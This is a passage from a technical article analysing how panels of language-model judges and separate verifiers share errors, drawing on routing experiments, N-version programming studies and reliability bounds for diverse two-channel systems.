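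The verifier's influence also depends on which ballot it replaces. If it replaces a randomly chosen judge's ballot, it can reverse a 4–3 vote only when that judge was in the majority. If it always replaces a majority ballot, its verdict decides every 4–3 vote.

| Policy | Programs tested | Accuracy | Faulty programs accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panel alone | 0% | 82.44% | about 265 |
| Pivotal votes, random ballot replaced | 16.2% | 84.26% | about 285 |
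| Pivotal votes, majority ballot replaced | 16.2% | 85.62% | about 300 |
| Best single judge | 0% | 87.16% | about 355 |
| Test signal alone | 100% | 87.60% | about 400 |

Checking the same number of programs at random and replacing a random ballot in each gave an accuracy of only 82.74%, so checking the pivotal votes worked better under this rule. But 370 of the panel's 569 errors were on programs without a pivotal vote, so even a perfect verifier could have raised accuracy to only 88.6%.

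The last column follows from the error rates that Shu reports, and it moves in the opposite direction to accuracy. Only about 60 of the panel's 265 or so false accepts fell on pivotal votes, so *s* was about 23%. The partial test run never rejects a program that would pass the full set, so all its mistakes are false accepts. On the pivotal votes, it replaced the panel's 60 or so false accepts and 140 false rejects with about 96 false accepts. Margin gating improved accuracy by accepting correct programs that the panel had rejected, but it also let more faulty ones through.

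Before Shu, Akinfaderin and Diallo had used the gate in a system for logic problems, which called a symbolic solver when five models split three to two. Shu contributed the proof and the measurements. All the panel sizes and benchmarks he tried showed gains on pivotal votes, but he compared the ways of replacing a ballot after seeing the data, and all his tasks involve code.

### A ballot or a veto

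Zhou and Lin's results favour checking unanimous acceptances when the verifier can veto an output, but Shu's proof shows that checking them is useless when the verifier's verdict only replaces one judge's vote. If three judges wrongly accept an output and the verifier rejects it, replacing one vote still leaves a two-to-one majority for acceptance, whereas a veto rejects the output.

| Judges accepting, out of three | Verifier replaces one ballot | Verifier has a veto over acceptances |
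|---|---|---|
| 3 | No effect | Can reject |
| 2 | Can reject | Can reject |
| 1 | Can accept | No effect |
| 0 | No effect | No effect |

A verifier with one vote should therefore receive the outputs on which the panel's vote was close, and a verifier with a veto, as in JuryProbe, should receive the outputs the panel accepted. With three judges, every split vote is decided by one vote, so disagreement routing and margin gating select the same outputs. With a larger panel, the selections differ, and disagreement routing would have sent 71% of Shu's programs to the verifier, compared with 16.2% under margin gating.

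Whether the verifier should have a veto or a single vote depends on which errors it makes. A veto cannot add a false accept, but it makes every false reject by the verifier final. If the verifier rejects one correct output in ten, a veto over all acceptances discards about a tenth of the correct outputs that the panel had accepted. A single vote changes the result only when the panel is closely divided, which limits both this loss and the protection against false accepts. An operator needs the veto when false accepts are the main danger.

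An operator who can't check every acceptance has to choose which ones to check. In Zhou and Lin's data, the vote margin helps with this choice for Entity claims but not for Number claims. If half of the incoming Entity claims are false, about 26% of those accepted by two votes to one are false, compared with 8% of those accepted unanimously. Checking only the two-to-one acceptances would catch 71% of the false accepts with 43% of the references needed to check every acceptance. On Number claims, unanimous acceptances are no more reliable than split ones. A labelled probe can show whether the margin is a useful guide. If some faults are much more harmful than others, the operator can also send certain types of case to the verifier regardless of the vote.

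### Whether the panel is needed at all

The verifier often does better without the panel. In Shu's experiment, the test signal alone and the best single judge were each more accurate than every policy that used the panel. Zhou and Lin's verifier made no errors when it checked every Number and Entity claim.

The usual reason for using a panel is to spare the operator many expensive or slow checks, such as searches for trusted references. Li and colleagues' cascade shows that a cheap first stage can save money without losing accuracy, although the saving varies. On two harder sets of problems, the cascade had to escalate 74% of cases to match GPT-6 and saved only a quarter of the fee. In Shu's case, running the tests takes 49 milliseconds and a single judge call takes 5.72 seconds, so it would be quicker to test every program and skip the judges.

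Shu also points out that an audit rule may require verdicts from several providers, or that an operator may want the system to keep working if one model goes down or changes unexpectedly. He did not test these benefits. Even if a rule requires several judges to vote, the operator could still give the verifier a veto over every acceptance.

A stronger reason to keep the panel is that it accepted fewer faulty programs, which accuracy doesn't show because it treats false accepts and false rejects as equally bad. Of the roughly 635 faulty programs, the test signal alone accepted about 400 and the panel about 265. If the operator required both to accept, at most about 265 faulty programs would get through. The tests would reject none of the correct programs that the panel had accepted, but the 300 or so correct programs that the panel rejects would be lost. As with Zhou and Lin's self-contradictory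 claims, the panel caught faults that the verifier missed.

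## What independent errors means, and how much depends on it

When the verifier checks every output the panel accepts, the share of wrong outputs that gets through is

P(panel accepts) × P(verifier accepts, given that the panel accepted)

An operator can estimate the first factor by running the panel on a labelled probe. The second is harder to estimate because it requires wrong outputs that the panel has accepted, and a good panel accepts few of them. If the panel and verifier miss faults independently, the operator can use the verifier's miss rate on all wrong outputs instead. The third premise is slightly weaker than independence, because it requires only that the second factor be no higher than this overall rate.

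### The cost of overlap

Let *a* be the panel's miss rate on wrong outputs and *b* the verifier's. If their misses are independent, both miss a share *ab*.

To correct this for overlap, let *X* be 1 if the panel accepts a given wrong output and 0 if it rejects it, and let *Y* be the same for the verifier. Both miss the output when *XY* is 1. The average of a product equals the product of the averages plus the covariance, so the joint miss rate is *ab* + Cov(*X*, *Y*). The phi coefficient is this covariance divided by the two standard deviations, √(*a*(1 − *a*)) and √(*b*(1 − *b*)). Therefore

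joint miss rate = *ab* + φ√(*a*(1 − *a*)*b*(1 − *b*))

Suppose the panel misses 20% of wrong outputs and the verifier misses 5%.

| φ | Wrong outputs that both miss | Verifier's miss rate on the panel's false accepts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 5% |
| 0.1 | 1.9% | 9% |
| 0.2 | 2.7% | 14% |
| 0.3 | 3.6% | 18% |
| 0.46 | 5.0% | 25% |

The joint rate can't exceed the verifier's own 5%, which it reaches at a phi of 0.46. A phi of 0.3 is therefore about two-thirds of the way from independence to complete overlap, even though the phi scale runs to 1. A negative phi would bring the joint rate below 1%. The third premise holds whenever phi, measured on wrong outputs, is zero or negative.

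If the verifier misses fewer wrong outputs than the panel, assuming independence can understate false accepts by a factor of up to 1/*a*, where *a* is the panel's miss rate. That limit is five here, and twenty for a panel that misses 5% of wrong outputs. Multiplying the two miss rates is therefore riskiest with a good panel, which is also when it gives the lowest estimate of false accepts.

### Independence over which outputs

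An error correlation of zero over one set of outputs doesn't imply zero over another.

In a hypothetical set of 100 wrong outputs and 100 correct ones, the panel accepts 40 of the wrong outputs and rejects none of the correct ones. The verifier accepts 10 of the wrong outputs and rejects 30 of the correct ones. Each therefore errs on 40 of the 200 outputs, and if they erred independently over all 200, they would share 8 errors. If they do share 8, phi is 0, but all 8 are wrong outputs that both accepted, and independence among the wrong outputs would predict only 4. The verifier then misses 20% of the panel's false accepts, twice its overall miss rate. Phi over all outputs doesn't show this because the verifier also rejects correct outputs that the panel accepts.

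Measuring correlation over correct and wrong outputs together can also make independent misses look correlated. If two components independently miss 40 of the 100 wrong outputs each, and never reject any of the 100 correct ones, they share 16 misses. Phi is then zero among the wrong outputs but 0.25 over all 200. Only the figure for wrong outputs matters for false accepts.

A different condition is that components are independent among wrong outputs of equal difficulty. Kohli tests for this by simulation. He measures an item's difficulty by how much 100 human annotators disagreed about it, sorts the items into three groups, and estimates each judge's error rates separately by group and correct label. He then simulates panels whose judges vote independently at those rates. If the real panel does worse than the simulated ones, the difficulty he measured can't explain the whole gap. On his main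 dataset, it explained only a small part. Another kind of difficulty could still explain more, since an item that people readily agree on can be hard for every model.

### How difficulty creates overlap

Two components can make mistakes independently within each kind of output and still miss the same outputs far more often than their overall miss rates predict. Suppose 800 of 1,000 wrong outputs are easy to catch and 200 are hard. The panel misses 5% of the easy ones and 80% of the hard ones, the verifier misses 1% of the easy ones and 21% of the hard ones, and their misses are independent within each group. Overall, the panel misses 20% and the verifier misses 5%, so those rates alone would predict that both miss the same 10 outputs. The expected number is 34.

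| | Easy | Hard | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |
| Panel misses | 40 | 160 | 200 |
| Verifier would miss | 8 | 42 | 50 |
| Both miss | 0.4 | 33.6 | 34 |

The overall miss rates are again 20% and 5%, so if the errors were independent, 1% of the wrong outputs, or 10, would get past both components. Instead, 34 do, and phi is about 0.28. The errors are correlated even though the verifier copies nothing from the panel, because the verifier receives a harder set of outputs. Of the wrong outputs that the panel accepts, 80% are hard, compared with 20% of all wrong outputs.

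This correlation matters even though the two components have no common flaw, because the 34 false accepts do the same damage whatever caused them. The cause does affect which remedy the operator should choose. If hard outputs are recognizable in advance, for example because they concern exact dates, the operator can send them to a person. If both components rely on the same faulty source, a different source may help more.

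The mix of outputs can also change after the operator has measured it. If the share of hard outputs doubles to 40%, the share that both components miss rises from 3.4% to almost 7%, even though neither component has become worse at any kind of output.

### Separately written programs

Engineers of safety-critical software met the same problem decades ago. In N-version programming, separate teams write programs to the same specification, and the system follows the majority of their results. Its proponents hoped that the teams would make different mistakes. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) dates the proposal to 1978 and describes new experiments with it, now that language models have made extra versions cheap to produce.

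*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, wrote 27 programs for a simplified anti-missile system and were told not to discuss the work with one another. Before entering the experiment, each program had to pass a different set of 200 random tests, so that the tests would not filter out the same faults from every program. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million further cases and compared the results with those of a heavily tested reference program.

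Six of the programs never failed, and the least reliable failed on less than 1% of the cases. Yet two or more programs failed together on 1,255 cases, when independent errors would predict about 126. On two of those cases, eight programs failed.

In some pairs, one version failed on every case that the other did. Version 8, from Virginia, failed on 323 cases, and version 20, from California, failed on all of them. If their failures were independent, their failure rates would predict less than one shared failure in the million cases. A system that relied on version 20 to catch version 8's failures would have caught none. Phi for this pair is only about 0.59 because version 20 also failed on 613 other cases.

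The mistakes were often subtle. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gives wrong answers when the arithmetic has limited precision. More than one forgot that three points can lie on a line in two different arrangements. About half of the faults involved two or more programs, and the programmers named very similar parts of the task as the hardest.

Knight and Leveson limited their conclusion to this one application. The programs were short (327 to 1,004 lines), and most of the programmers had little professional experience, although the one with the most real-time experience also made several of the common mistakes. Supporters of N-version programming attacked the experiment. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused them of misstating what it involved.

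A second component can be well worth having even when its failures are correlated with the first's. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) point out in *Modelling software design diversity* that majority votes among three of the 27 programs were, on average, about ten times as reliable as single programs. But some trios were considerably less reliable than some single programs, so an operator can't tell from the average benefit how a particular pair will perform.

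### Why independent work does not produce independent failures

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had already shown mathematically why separate development is not enough. They imagine a population of programmers and consider, for each input, the share of them whose programs would fail on it. Later writers call this share the input's difficulty, θ. Developing two programs independently means drawing two programmers at random from the population. On an input of difficulty θ, both programs then fail with probability θ². Averaged over all inputs, the chance that both fail is

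(average of θ)² + variance of θ

The variance is zero only if every input that can occur is equally difficult. Otherwise, independently developed programs fail together more often, on average, than they would if their failures were independent. Eckhardt and Lee illustrate this with two coins that both land tails with probability 0.4 under one condition and 0.6 under another. If the two conditions are equally likely, each coin lands tails half the time, but both land tails 26% of the time instead of 25%.

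A difference of one percentage point is harmless, but the error from assuming independence grows quickly when failures are rare and the system has many versions. Eckhardt and Lee consider a hypothetical population of programs that fail on about two inputs in 10,000. If the versions failed independently, a majority vote among five would bring the failure rate below one in a billion, but with the variation in input difficulty they assumed, it takes seventeen versions.

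The theorem is about averages over many draws, so a particular pair of programs can have no failures in common. For a routed policy, the theory gives a reason to expect shared failures, but only a test of the actual panel and verifier can show how many they share.

### Different methods

Two programmers drawn from the same population find the same inputs difficult. Littlewood and Miller (1989) extended the model to versions that teams deliberately develop by different methods. Each method now has its own difficulty for each input, θ<sub>A</sub> and θ<sub>B</sub>. With average failure rates *a* and *b*, the chance that both versions fail becomes

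*ab* + Cov(θ<sub>A</sub>, θ<sub>B</sub>)

Unlike a variance, a covariance can be negative. If one method tends to succeed where the other struggles, the two fail together less often than independent versions would. Littlewood's *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures* reaches the same conclusion with a model originally developed for hardware failures.

The earlier example of 1,000 wrong outputs shows how large the benefit can be. Suppose the panel stays the same, but the new verifier misses 6% of the outputs that are easy for the panel and 1% of those that are hard for it. Both the old and new verifiers miss 50 of the 1,000, so an operator comparing their overall miss rates would see no difference. But only about 4 wrong outputs now get past both the panel and the verifier, compared with 34 before and 10 if their errors were independent.

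This is the best theoretical argument for pairing model judges with a verifier that works differently, such as by running code or reading a trusted document. It shows that such a pair can share fewer misses than it would if their errors were independent, but doesn't guarantee it. On the self-contradictory claims in Zhou and Lin, which seem a favourable case, the panel missed 1.3% and the verifier missed 13.8%. If those errors were independent, both would miss about 0.2% of the claims, but they both missed 0.9%. These figures come from so few distinct claims that they are only weak evidence of overlap, but they don't support the idea that the change of method produced a negative correlation.

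Later improvements can also make two methods more alike. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* examines how debugging makes each version of a program more reliable but may leave the versions less diverse. An operator who repeatedly tunes the panel and the verifier on the same labelled examples runs a similar risk. Both get better at catching the faults in those examples, but the remaining faults may be ones that neither was tuned to catch.

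### A second check that may be perfect

In *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, Littlewood and Rushby (2012) developed a way to multiply two probabilities without claiming that two fallible components fail independently. They worked from the case of Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station with two protection systems, either of which could shut down the reactor. The primary system ran on about 100,000 lines of code, so nobody could plausibly claim that it was free of faults. The secondary system was hard-wired and much simpler.

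Call the complex system A and the simple one B. B is perfect if it would never suffer a critical failure, however long it ran. The pair can fail only if A fails and B is imperfect. Littlewood and Rushby then assume the worst about an imperfect B, namely that it fails every time A does. Whether B is perfect is a fact about B as a whole and doesn't change from one demand to the next, so a failure of A on one demand carries no information about it. The pair's failure rate is therefore at most

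*p*<sub>A</sub> × *p*<sub>B</sub>

where *p*<sub>A</sub> is the probability that A fails on a demand and *p*<sub>B</sub> is the probability that B is imperfect.

The argument depends on this unusual definition of *p*<sub>B</sub>. A verifier known to miss 5% of wrong outputs is certainly imperfect, so its *p*<sub>B</sub> is 1 and the bound is just the panel's own miss rate. The argument therefore doesn't help with any model-based verifier that has a measured error rate, or with the partial test runs in Shu's experiment, which accepted most of the faulty programs.

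A more plausible candidate is a small program that checks one exact property, such as whether the items on an invoice add up to the stated total. Suppose the panel misses 20% of wrong totals and there is a 5% chance that the checker has any relevant fault. The bound is 1%, the same product as in the first example, but here it combines a 95% chance that no wrong total gets through with a 5% chance that up to 20% of them do. Checking more invoices doesn't reduce this risk, because every check relies on the same program.

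The bound also assumes that *p*<sub>A</sub> and *p*<sub>B</sub> are known. In practice, people have to judge them, and evidence about one can change their view of the other. If A fails in a way that suggests its developers misunderstood the safety requirements, B's developers may have misunderstood them too. Littlewood and Rushby handle this by setting aside a probability *C* that some common cause defeats both systems. The bound then becomes

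*C* + (1 − *C*) × *p*<sub>A</sub> × *p*<sub>B</sub>

One suggested value of *C* for a carefully analysed safety system is about one in 100,000. Littlewood and Povyakalo's *Conservative reasoning about epistemic uncertainty for the probability of failure on demand* returns to uncertain probabilities. For the invoice checker, a 1% chance that the operator has specified the wrong total would double the bound to about 2%. Verifying the checker's code more thoroughly would not reduce that added 1%.

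### What more judges can add

Overlap also limits what a panel gains from its size. In Condorcet's jury theorem, if each of an odd number *k* of independent voters is right with probability *p*, the probability that the majority is right is

Σ C(*k*, *i*) *p*<sup>*i*</sup> (1 − *p*)<sup>*k* − *i*</sup>, summed over every *i* greater than *k*/2

where C(*k*, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* voters out of *k*. A larger jury helps only if *p* is above one half. Below that, the probability falls towards 0 as *k* grows.

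An average accuracy above one half isn't enough when items differ in difficulty. Suppose each judge misses 10% of easy wrong outputs and 60% of hard ones, and one wrong output in five is hard. Each judge then misses 20% overall. The table compares a panel of these judges with a panel whose judges have a 20% chance of missing any wrong output, easy or hard. Both panels decide by majority, and their judges err independently on any given output.

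| Judges | Missed if all outputs are equally hard | Missed if one in five is hard |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 3 | 10.4% | 15.2% |
| 9 | 2.0% | 14.7% |
| 25 | under 0.1% | 16.9% |

Adding judges helps at first, because the majority stops missing faults in easy outputs. Adding more then raises the miss rate, because most judges are wrong about the hard outputs and a larger panel is more likely to side with them. With enough judges, the panel catches every easy fault and misses every hard one, so its miss rate returns to 20%. Eckhardt and Lee found the same pattern for software, including cases in which reliability peaks at a moderate number of versions and then declines.

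Kohli expresses the limit on a panel as a number of effective votes, with a formula from survey statistics. Suppose all *k* judges err equally often and every pair has the same error correlation φ. The share of judges who err on an item then has a variance (1 + (*k* − 1)φ)/*k* times that of a single judge's error. For *n* independent judges, the multiplier would be 1/*n*. Setting the two equal gives

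effective votes = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)φ)

As *k* grows, this approaches 1/φ. With Kohli's average correlation of 0.39, five judges are worth almost 2 independent ones, nine are worth about 2.2, and no number of similar judges could be worth more than about 2.6. Halving the correlation to 0.2 would raise the value of nine judges to 3.5, so finding less similar judges would help far more than adding similar ones. Real pairs of judges don't all have the same correlation, but Kohli got nearly the same result from a calculation that doesn't assume they do.

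The formula uses only correlations between pairs of judges, which don't determine how often the whole panel fails together. Suppose there are four equally common kinds of wrong output. All three judges miss the first kind, only judge 1 misses the second, only judge 2 misses the third, and only judge 3 misses the fourth. Each judge then misses half of the wrong outputs, and any two judges both miss a quarter, as they would if they were independent. Phi is therefore 0 for every pair, and the formula gives three effective votes. But all three judges miss a quarter of the wrong outputs together, twice the one-eighth expected under full independence. That doubling matters more than the number of effective votes for a policy that trusts unanimous acceptance.

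### When effective votes stay flat and decisions improve

When Shu replaced one of seven judges with the result of a partial test run, the panel's accuracy rose by 1.8 percentage points. He had expected effective votes to rise, but they stayed almost the same, at 2.57 compared with 2.61, a difference within the margin of error.

He attributes this to averaging. The whole gain came from the four-to-three votes, where accuracy rose by 11.2 points. The effective-votes figure pools errors across all the programs, so it gives no extra weight to the votes that the tests could change.

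The formula also leaves out how accurate each voter is. The test signal was right about 88% of the time and the average judge about 74%, so replacing a judge with the test signal usually put a more accurate voter on the panel. But the test signal's errors were about as correlated with the judges' errors (0.31) as the judges' errors were with one another (0.28), so the replacement barely changed the correlation or the number of effective votes.

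The overlap still did some harm. Shu built 2,000 artificial signals with the same overall accuracy as the tests but with errors scattered at random over the programs. On the four-to-three votes, these signals raised accuracy by an average of 14.6 points, compared with 11.2 for the real tests. The real tests were less accurate on the programs that divided the panel than on programs in general, which reduced their gain by about a quarter.

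## Evidence that judges make the same mistakes

In a May 2026 preprint, Kohli measured how often judges make the same mistakes in natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. The nine judges came from seven model families: GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Llama 4 Maverick and Scout, Qwen3-32B, Mistral Large 3, and DeepSeek-V3.

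He used 1,000 items from each of three datasets. MNLI and SNLI use the task just described, and AlphaNLI involves choosing which of two hypotheses better explains a situation. Each of these items has answers from 100 people, and Kohli counts the most common answer as correct. He also ran the judges on 1,000 items from RewardBench, where they choose the better of two responses.

| Dataset | Mean φ | Effective votes | Panel accuracy | Best single judge | Simulated independent panel |
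|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 0.391 | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| SNLI | 0.354 | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 0.328 | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench | 0.440 | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

On MNLI, the main dataset, nine judges did no better than the best one alone, and on the other datasets they did worse. An operator can't know which judge is best without labelled items, but Kohli's figures suggest that a few hundred labels may help more than eight extra judges.

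All nine judges were right on 290 of the MNLI items and all nine were wrong on 51. If each judge had erred independently at its own error rate, the expected numbers would be about 29 and 0.04. The judges picked the same wrong label on 29 of the 51 and split between the two wrong labels on the other 22. Unanimous verdicts were therefore right 90.9% of the time (290 out of 319), compared with 63.1% for split verdicts.

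The last column of the table comes from the simulation described earlier, in which each judge keeps its own error rates but votes independently. Over 10,000 runs per item, the majority was right about 94% of the time on MNLI, because correct judges usually outvote mistaken ones when errors are independent. The real panel was 22 percentage points less accurate (95% confidence interval 19.5 to 24.1). This gap measures how much the judges depend on one another. An operator couldn't recover the lost accuracy by using the same judges more cleverly, since nobody has nine such judges with independent errors.

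Rewording the question, reversing the order of the labels and adding randomness to the answers all made little difference, leaving the number of effective votes between 2.15 and 2.18. When Kohli asked the judges to reason step by step, the number of effective votes fell to 1.94 and the panel's accuracy to 69.2%.

### Different companies, similar errors

Choosing judges from different companies would have helped very little in Kohli's panel. The two pairs from the same company had correlations of about 0.44, compared with an average of 0.39 for pairs from different companies. The three most correlated pairs were all from different companies: Claude with Gemini (0.60), GPT-4o with Claude (0.59) and Mistral with DeepSeek (0.56). Keeping only the best judge from each family reduced the panel to 1.93 effective votes, because the best judges tended to fail on the same items.

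Language models also share errors on tasks other than judging. Kim, Garg and colleagues studied more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). According to Kohli, they found that models agreed on wrong answers 60% of the time on some benchmarks. This figure needs a different baseline from a phi coefficient. If two models both get a four-option question wrong, they will choose the same wrong option a third of the time by chance, assuming the wrong options are equally tempting.

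### Can a better voting rule help?

Kohli tried two established alternatives to a simple majority. The Dawid–Skene method estimates each judge's error rates from the votes, without correct labels. The other gives more weight to judges that were more accurate on labelled items. Dawid–Skene produced the largest improvement on AlphaNLI, raising accuracy from 88.7% to 89.5% and closing about 11% of the gap to the simulated panel. On MNLI, Dawid–Skene lowered accuracy to 70.7%, and weighting by accuracy raised it only to 72.2%.

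The panel was wrong on 280 MNLI items. On 51 of these, no judge gave the right label, so no weighting of the votes could produce it. On the other 229, at least one judge was right, but the panel chose a different label. To recover those items, a method has to identify when the minority is right. The judges' accuracies ranged only from 64% to 72%, so weighting votes by accuracy gives them nearly equal weights and seldom overturns a majority. Dawid–Skene has the further problem of assuming that judges err independently once the correct answer is fixed, so it can treat a shared error as good evidence.

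The 11% limit leaves out a third method, which chooses weights to reduce correlated errors. This method closed 20.6% of the gap on RewardBench but lowered AlphaNLI accuracy to 86.2%, below that of a simple majority vote, and Kohli set it aside as unstable. His results are good evidence that the usual methods fail on these panels, but they don't support his stronger claim that no weighting scheme can do better.

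Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, had more success by modelling the dependence between each pair of judges. Let *J*<sub>j</sub> be 1 if judge *j* votes yes and 0 if it votes no. For items whose true label is *y*, their model makes the probability of a set of votes proportional to

exp(Σ *h*<sub>j</sub> *J*<sub>j</sub> + Σ *W*<sub>jk</sub> *J*<sub>j</sub> *J*<sub>k</sub>)

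where the second sum runs over every pair of judges. The number *h*<sub>j</sub> sets how readily judge *j* votes yes. The coupling *W*<sub>jk</sub> is positive if judges *j* and *k* tend to vote yes together and negative if they tend not to. Both can take different values for *y* = 0 and *y* = 1.

If the correlation between judges' votes depends on the true answer, the majority verdict can be the less likely answer. Suppose yes and no are equally common, and each of three judges is right 60% of the time in either case. Judge 1 votes independently of the other two. Judges 2 and 3 always vote together when the true answer is no, but when it is yes, they both vote yes only 25% of the time. The probability that judge 1 votes no and the others vote yes is 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.10 when the true answer is yes and 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 when it is no. The majority vote is then yes, but no is 2.4 times as likely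 to be correct. A calculation that assumed all three judges vote independently would make yes 1.5 times as likely as no.

Balasubramanian and colleagues also prove that agreement among judges can reveal the answer even when individual votes cannot. In one constructed case, every judge votes yes half the time whatever the answer, but the judges tend to agree when the answer is yes and not when it is no. As the panel grows, a rule that uses agreement becomes almost perfect, while a rule that assumes independence can only guess the more common label. Real judges are unlikely to behave so neatly, so the experiments matter more than this proof.

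The toxicity test used 4,000 online comments and counted a comment as toxic if at least half of its human annotators had called it toxic. The model was fitted to the votes of six judges, without the labels. A simple majority vote classified 69% of the test comments correctly, and a weighted vote that assumes independence classified 72%. The model scored 77% with the same couplings for toxic and non-toxic comments, and 79% with separate ones. In a poster at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, Balasubramanian and colleagues reported results that were little or no better with about ten judges: 69.4% for the rule that assumes independence, and 78.0% and 79.2% for the two versions of the model.

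These gains are far larger than any Kohli found, but only part of them requires couplings in the final decision. When the couplings are the same for both labels, they cancel out, and the best rule is again a weighted vote with a cut-off. The step from 72% to 77% therefore comes from better weights and a better cut-off. Fitting a weighted vote directly to labelled comments might give much the same weights and cut-off.

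Which errors disappeared also matters for a routed policy. The toxicity results give only overall accuracy, and a rule could gain ten points by flagging fewer harmless comments while accepting as many toxic ones as before. A rule that uses only the votes must either accept or reject every unanimously accepted output, because the votes are identical whether the judges are right or wrong. Separating the two cases requires something other than the votes, such as a verifier with evidence.

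The fitted couplings are stronger evidence than Kohli's correlations that models from the same company resemble one another. On toxicity, the average coupling was 0.44 between Anthropic models, 0.49 between Meta models and 0.57 between DeepSeek models, compared with 0.30 between models from different companies. The pattern was weaker on the other two tasks, and in judging summaries the DeepSeek pair had a slightly lower coupling than models from different companies. Choosing judges from different companies may therefore help on some tasks, but measuring the couplings between judges is a better guide than relying on company names.

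### Altered facts and larger judges

Zhou and Lin provide more direct evidence on false accepts than Kohli does, because they count only false claims that judges missed. Their main false-consensus figures cover only claims that a stronger model, GPT-4o, had correctly rejected. This excludes claims that may be too obscure for any model to check from memory.

| False claims | Number | Mean φ | Accepted by all three judges | Lift |
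|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number, all | 300 | 0.402 | 19.3% | 2.69 |
| Number, rejected by GPT-4o | 214 | 0.386 | 15.9% | 3.13 |
| Entity, all | 300 | 0.368 | 3.0% | 13.19 |
| Entity, rejected by GPT-4o | 286 | 0.393 | 3.1% | 18.13 |

The correlations are close to Kohli's, even though the task, the models and the definition of an error differ. The lifts are much less similar because lift can rise steeply when errors are rare.

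The lift, the ratio of shared misses to the number expected by chance, is unstable when that expected number is small, so operators should read it alongside the count of shared misses. Among the filtered claims, the judges shared about 34 misses in the Number family, against 11 expected by chance, and 9 in the Entity family, against 0.5 expected. One more shared miss would raise the Number lift by less than 0.1 and the Entity lift by about 2. In an extreme case, where three judges each miss exactly one of 95 false claims, the lift is 95², or 9,025, if they all miss the same claim and 0 otherwise. On a control family of obvious numerical errors, the lift averaged 611 across the splits, with a standard deviation of 953.

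Larger models did not make more independent judges. On SciFact, the panel of larger models unanimously accepted 21 false claims, compared with 10 for the panel of smaller models. The difference could partly be luck, since the 95% intervals for the two rates overlap (7.3% to 16.3% and 2.9% to 9.4%). The average correlation between judges was also higher in the larger-model panel, at about 0.45 compared with 0.31. Some of the extra false accepts occurred because the larger-model panel accepted claims more readily in general. It accepted 73.2% of the true claims, while the smaller-model panel accepted 59.5%.

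### Stronger judges with less overlap

The best evidence on the other side comes from *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, June 2026). The researchers asked models whether an output met one specific requirement, such as covering a certain fact or following a project rule. The outputs were research reports and logs of coding agents, and the benchmark has 2,458 requirements. Two groups of people independently labelled every requirement and agreed on 90.4% of them. The researchers settled the rest by going back to the evidence.

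The errors of three of the strongest judges, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, overlapped by an average of only 16.1% on research reports and 20.6% on coding logs. Peng and colleagues conclude that failures depend more on the model than on how difficult the requirement is.

An overlap of 16.1% can't be compared directly with a phi of 0.39 because the two numbers measure different things. A common definition of overlap divides the number of errors that two judges share by the number that either of them makes. Unlike phi, this measure depends heavily on how often the judges err. Two independent judges that each err on 8% of items, about the rate of these models on research reports, would have an overlap of about 4%. If their overlap were 16.1% instead, they would share about 3.5 times as many errors as chance predicts, and phi would be about 0.21. Kohli's judges erred on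 about a third of the MNLI items. At that rate, independent judges would have an overlap of 19%, so 16.1% would mean slightly fewer shared errors than chance predicts.

If overlap instead means the share of one judge's errors that the other repeats, phi would be about 0.09. On either reading, these judges' errors are less correlated than those of Kohli's judges, but they still share more errors than independent judges would. The correlation may be lower because the models are newer, because the judges can find the evidence in the output itself, or because Peng and colleagues removed ambiguous requirements, about 6% of the original set. Their experiment doesn't show which of these matters most.

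Pooling false accepts with false rejects can also hide a shared blind spot. On coding logs, GPT-5.4 was strict and tended to treat optional conditions as required, while Gemini and Claude were more permissive and sometimes overlooked missing steps. GPT-5.4's false rejects therefore lower the average overlap, even if Gemini and Claude miss many of the same violations. Only 145 of the 843 coding requirements were unmet, so false accepts could be a small part of the errors used to calculate the 20.6%.

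Asking one model several times is a poor substitute for a second judge. Peng and colleagues took majority votes over repeated answers from the same model, and most of the improvement came within three to five votes. With GPT-OSS-120B, an open model, nine votes on coding requirements gave a balanced accuracy 3.6 points lower than a single vote. The model was usually wrong on about a fifth of the requirements, and repeating the question on those made a wrong majority more likely.

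### Hard items and disputed labels

Judges can appear to share mistakes because some items are hard for everyone, or because the label counted as correct is disputable. MNLI is useful for testing these explanations because its 100 human answers per item show how disputed each item is. It is also a demanding test, because at least 80% of the annotators agreed on only 179 of Kohli's 1,000 items.

Kohli shuffled each judge's errors among items with similar levels of human disagreement. This preserves only the correlation that comes from differences between those levels. The average phi fell from 0.391 to 0.060. On the 179 least disputed items alone, the panel provided 2.67 effective votes, which corresponds to a phi of about 0.30. In his simulation, allowing for three levels of human disagreement accounted for 6.8% of the 22-point gap, and allowing for ten accounted for 13.5%.

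Human disagreement therefore explains little of the correlation, but it explains much more about the items that every judge got wrong. Of those 51 items, 36 came from the most disputed third of the dataset and only five from the least disputed third. On 22 of them, fewer than half of the annotators had chosen the label counted as correct. On average, 35% of annotators had chosen the panel's answer. Many of these verdicts are better described as defensible minority readings than as mistakes, so 5.1% overstates how often all nine judges miss something obvious. The judges did share a definite bias, however. On 26 of the 51 items, they favoured "contradiction" where annotators had chosen another label, although contradiction is the right answer for only 16.5% of the dataset.

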